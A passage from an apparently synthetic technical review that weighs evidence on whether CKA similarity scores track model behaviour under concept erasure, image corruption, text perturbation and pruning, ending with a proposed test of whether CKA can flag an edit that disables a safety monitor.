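Depth could also matter. In Phi-3.5, Gemma-2 and OLMo-2, CKA falls most steeply in the last 6 percent of the network. After a patch there, few layers remain to restore the prompt's influence, whereas after a patch near the beginning, later layers can still draw on the system prompt. A stronger control would match the two groups of layers for depth and for the size of the replacement. The test also covers only code, so it provides no causal evidence about safety prompts.

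### Erasing a concept from the activations

With system prompts, changes in CKA and output can both reflect only how demanding the instruction is. Concept erasure separates the two changes more clearly because the researcher knows what information the edit should remove. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) compares several erasure methods on fixed activations from image and language networks. After each edit, Pont and Garth trained new linear probes, one for the task and one for the erased concept.

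Waterbirds contains pictures of land and water birds, and the concept to erase is the background. Jigsaw contains online comments. The task is to detect toxic ones, and the concept to erase is whether a comment mentions a gender or sexual orientation. Pont and Garth divided each dataset into four groups by task label and concept label, and reported task accuracy for the worst group. INLP, LEACE, RLACE and LEOPARD are existing erasure methods that usually keep CKA fairly high. Obliviator is a nonlinear method, and TCR-ERA is Pont and Garth's proposed method.

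| Dataset and edit | CKA with the original | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, no edit | 1 | 56.5% | 89.0% |
| Waterbirds, INLP, LEACE, RLACE or LEOPARD | 0.85 to 0.86 | 13.7% to 27.9% | 85.2% to 85.7% |
| Waterbirds, TCR-ERA | 0.62 | 71.2% | 89.7% |
| Jigsaw, no edit | 1 | 53.3% | 71.6% |
| Jigsaw, INLP, LEACE, RLACE or LEOPARD | about 0.99 | 52.6% to 55.6% | 65.8% to 67.6% |
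| Jigsaw, Obliviator | 0.17 | 52.6% | 64.4% |
| Jigsaw, TCR-ERA | 0.81 | 57.4% | 67.7% |

On Waterbirds, the edit with the lowest CKA in the table gave the best worst-group accuracy. On Jigsaw, LEACE and Obliviator both ended at 52.6 percent worst-group accuracy, although their CKA values were about 0.99 and 0.17. Neither result supports using CKA to predict a new probe's worst-group accuracy.

On Jigsaw, the four methods lowered overall accuracy by 4 to 6 points but barely changed worst-group accuracy, which was already 53.3 percent before any edit. Pont and Garth present these scores as an example of high CKA alongside serious damage to the task, but the damage is clearer on Waterbirds. There, the worst group lost at least half its accuracy while overall accuracy fell by less than 4 points. However, CKA was only about 0.86 on Waterbirds, so that result does not show what can happen at 0.99.

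Probing for the erased concept gives stronger evidence that CKA can stay near 1 when information is lost. Before the edits, a linear probe on Jigsaw could identify the concept with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of about 71 percent. Each of the four methods lowered this to below 55 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent, while CKA stayed near 0.99. Deleting directions that hold 2 percent of the squared variance lowers CKA only to about 0.99.

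Most of the information about the concept nevertheless survived the edits. A nonlinear probe identified the concept with a balanced accuracy of 66 to 68 percent after the edits, compared with 71 percent before. The high CKA was consistent with this, but it did not show that linear probes could hardly detect the concept any more.

TCR-ERA optimises the edit to remove the concept while preserving task performance, so the combination of low CKA and good accuracy is partly by design. Unoptimised changes may not lower CKA as much while keeping accuracy high.

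### Corrupted satellite images

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into activations, on four sets of satellite and aerial images. For each encoder, they trained a linear probe on clean images and applied it unchanged to images with added cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. They computed debiased CKA for the 15 encoders with comparable intermediate layers.

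Every encoder's CKA fell as severity increased, and so did average accuracy. Under the cloud perturbation, accuracy fell from 84 percent on clean images to 34 percent at the third severity level and 15 percent at the fifth.

Comparing encoders at the same severity gives a different result. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the encoders by CKA and by the increase in calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Higher CKA went with a larger increase in calibration error in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity, with a median rank correlation of 0.39. Six of the 15 correlations were statistically significant, but the tests are not independent because they all used the same encoders.

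Much of the pattern comes from a difference between encoders trained on satellite or aerial images and encoders trained on ordinary photographs:

| Average over encoders | Satellite or aerial images | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CKA at the mildest severity | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| CKA at the highest severity | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Participation ratio on clean images | 13 | 31 |
| Correlation between an image's displacement and the probe's confidence | −0.07 | −0.17 |
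| Images with large displacement, high confidence and a wrong answer | 14% | 6% |

Displacement here is the distance between an image's clean and corrupted activations. A good confidence score should fall as that distance grows, but for the satellite encoders it hardly did. A displacement is "large" if it is above the median for the condition, so half of all images have large displacements however little their activations move. The last row therefore shows that the satellite encoders made more confident mistakes among the images whose activations moved most in each encoder. It does not show that activations moved further in the satellite encoders.

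Lehmann and colleagues suggest that training on satellite images favours features that resist perturbation, so the probe's inputs carry little sign of it. CKA could also account for part of the apparent rigidity, because evenly spread noise lowers the score less when the participation ratio is low. CKA would also not detect a shift that cloud caused equally in every image's activations, even if the shift changed the fixed probe's outputs.

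CKA can stay high even when an encoder performs poorly. The encoder Clay's CKA stayed above 0.8 under the heaviest cloud, where its calibration error was about 0.7. Since nearly all encoders erred towards overconfidence, an error that large implies an accuracy of at most about 30 percent.

Another encoder, Panopticon, had a similarly high average CKA of 0.79 but made the fewest confident errors of any encoder. Lehmann and colleagues therefore treat rigidity as associated with overconfidence but not enough to cause it. The two groups of encoders also differ in architecture and size, and the CKA analysis used one random seed.

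### Altered text

For language models, the corresponding experiment is to corrupt the text. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered 300 passages from Wikipedia in six ways and measured the effect on GPT-2, an older language model. Output divergence is the share of the generated text that would need editing to turn one output into the other. Negative log-likelihood measures how improbable the model finds a text, and it was 3.9 for the clean passages. At a perturbation rate of 30 percent the results were:

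| Perturbation | Output divergence | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.2 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.80 | 7.2 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.6 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.4 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.4 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 6.0 |

CKA generally fell as the perturbation rate increased. It was lowest for random characters and typos, which also changed the output most, and comparatively high for shuffling, which changed the output least. CKA matched negative log-likelihood less well, because random tokens raised negative log-likelihood most. Chan and colleagues show CKA only as a heat map and don't compute its correlation with either measure, so the strength of the relation is unknown.

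Misaligned rows may account for part of the agreement between CKA and output divergence. Character, typo, word and synonym changes can all split one token into several, so that every later position holds a different part of the text. Chan and colleagues cut the passages to equal length, which makes CKA computable but does not realign the rows. They warn that the low scores combine the effect of misalignment with that of the perturbation itself.

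Chan and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, replacing tokens at the same positions either with random tokens or with tokens chosen by HotFlip, an attack that searches for replacements that especially disrupt the model. With 30 percent of tokens replaced, HotFlip raised negative log-likelihood to 11.0, compared with 8.5 for random tokens, and output divergence to 0.64, compared with 0.57. It also lowered CKA further. CKA therefore tracked behaviour when the number and position of edits were held constant, though only for one model and one pair of conditions. The absolute CKA scores are hard to compare with those of other studies because Chan and colleagues removed the five units with the largest variance before computing CKA.

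### Pruned weights

Pruning, which removes connections from a trained network, could provide another test. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) deleted the smallest weights from small image classifiers without retraining them. They measured accuracy but not CKA, so their study doesn't show whether the two change together. They leave the relation between their results and CKA to future work.

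A pruning study by Jankowski and colleagues offers a demanding case for a future comparison of CKA with behaviour. A network that distinguishes the digits 0 and 7 kept its accuracy through more pruning than one that distinguishes 7 and 9. When the researchers replaced every weight with its sign, the accuracy of the 7-versus-9 network fell almost to chance. Deleting the smallest weights then restored much of that accuracy. A similarity score that tracked behaviour would have to rise again as they deleted more weights.

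CKA might track behaviour under larger perturbations. If the original weights are normally distributed, their cosine similarity with the sign-only weights is 0.80. Deleting the 45 percent of weights that were originally smallest in magnitude raises it to 0.90, because replacing a weight with its sign exaggerates the smallest ones most. It is an open question whether the hidden activations also become more similar.

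### Correlation across conditions and detection of one change

In the satellite study, lower CKA goes with lower accuracy when the same encoder is tested at different severities, but higher CKA goes with worse calibration when different encoders are compared at the same severity. A reported correlation between CKA and behaviour should therefore specify what varies. Usama and Chang's correlation of 0.761 comes from differences between models, so a developer cannot use it to decide whether a new system prompt has changed the behaviour of one model.

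A correlation of that size leaves many errors even if it is used only to rank models. If the two quantities are jointly normal, the model with more changed layers would show the smaller change in output in about 22 percent of pairs.

Testing whether CKA can detect a consequential change requires a different experiment. Suppose a developer wants to know whether an edit has disabled a safety monitor. They would first define the failure, such as a certain rise in missed warnings, and collect edits that cause it and edits that don't. They would then choose a CKA cut-off and count how many harmful and how many harmless edits fall below it, using only edits and models that played no part in choosing the cut-off.

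None of these five studies reports a test of whether CKA tracks behaviour under larger perturbations. On Jigsaw, a CKA cut-off of 0.95 would have missed all four edits that brought the linear concept probe close to chance. With system prompts, the same cut-off flags about half the layers when a user asks for a persona, a large but intended change. A fair test would also compare CKA with running the monitor before and after the edit and counting how many verdicts change.
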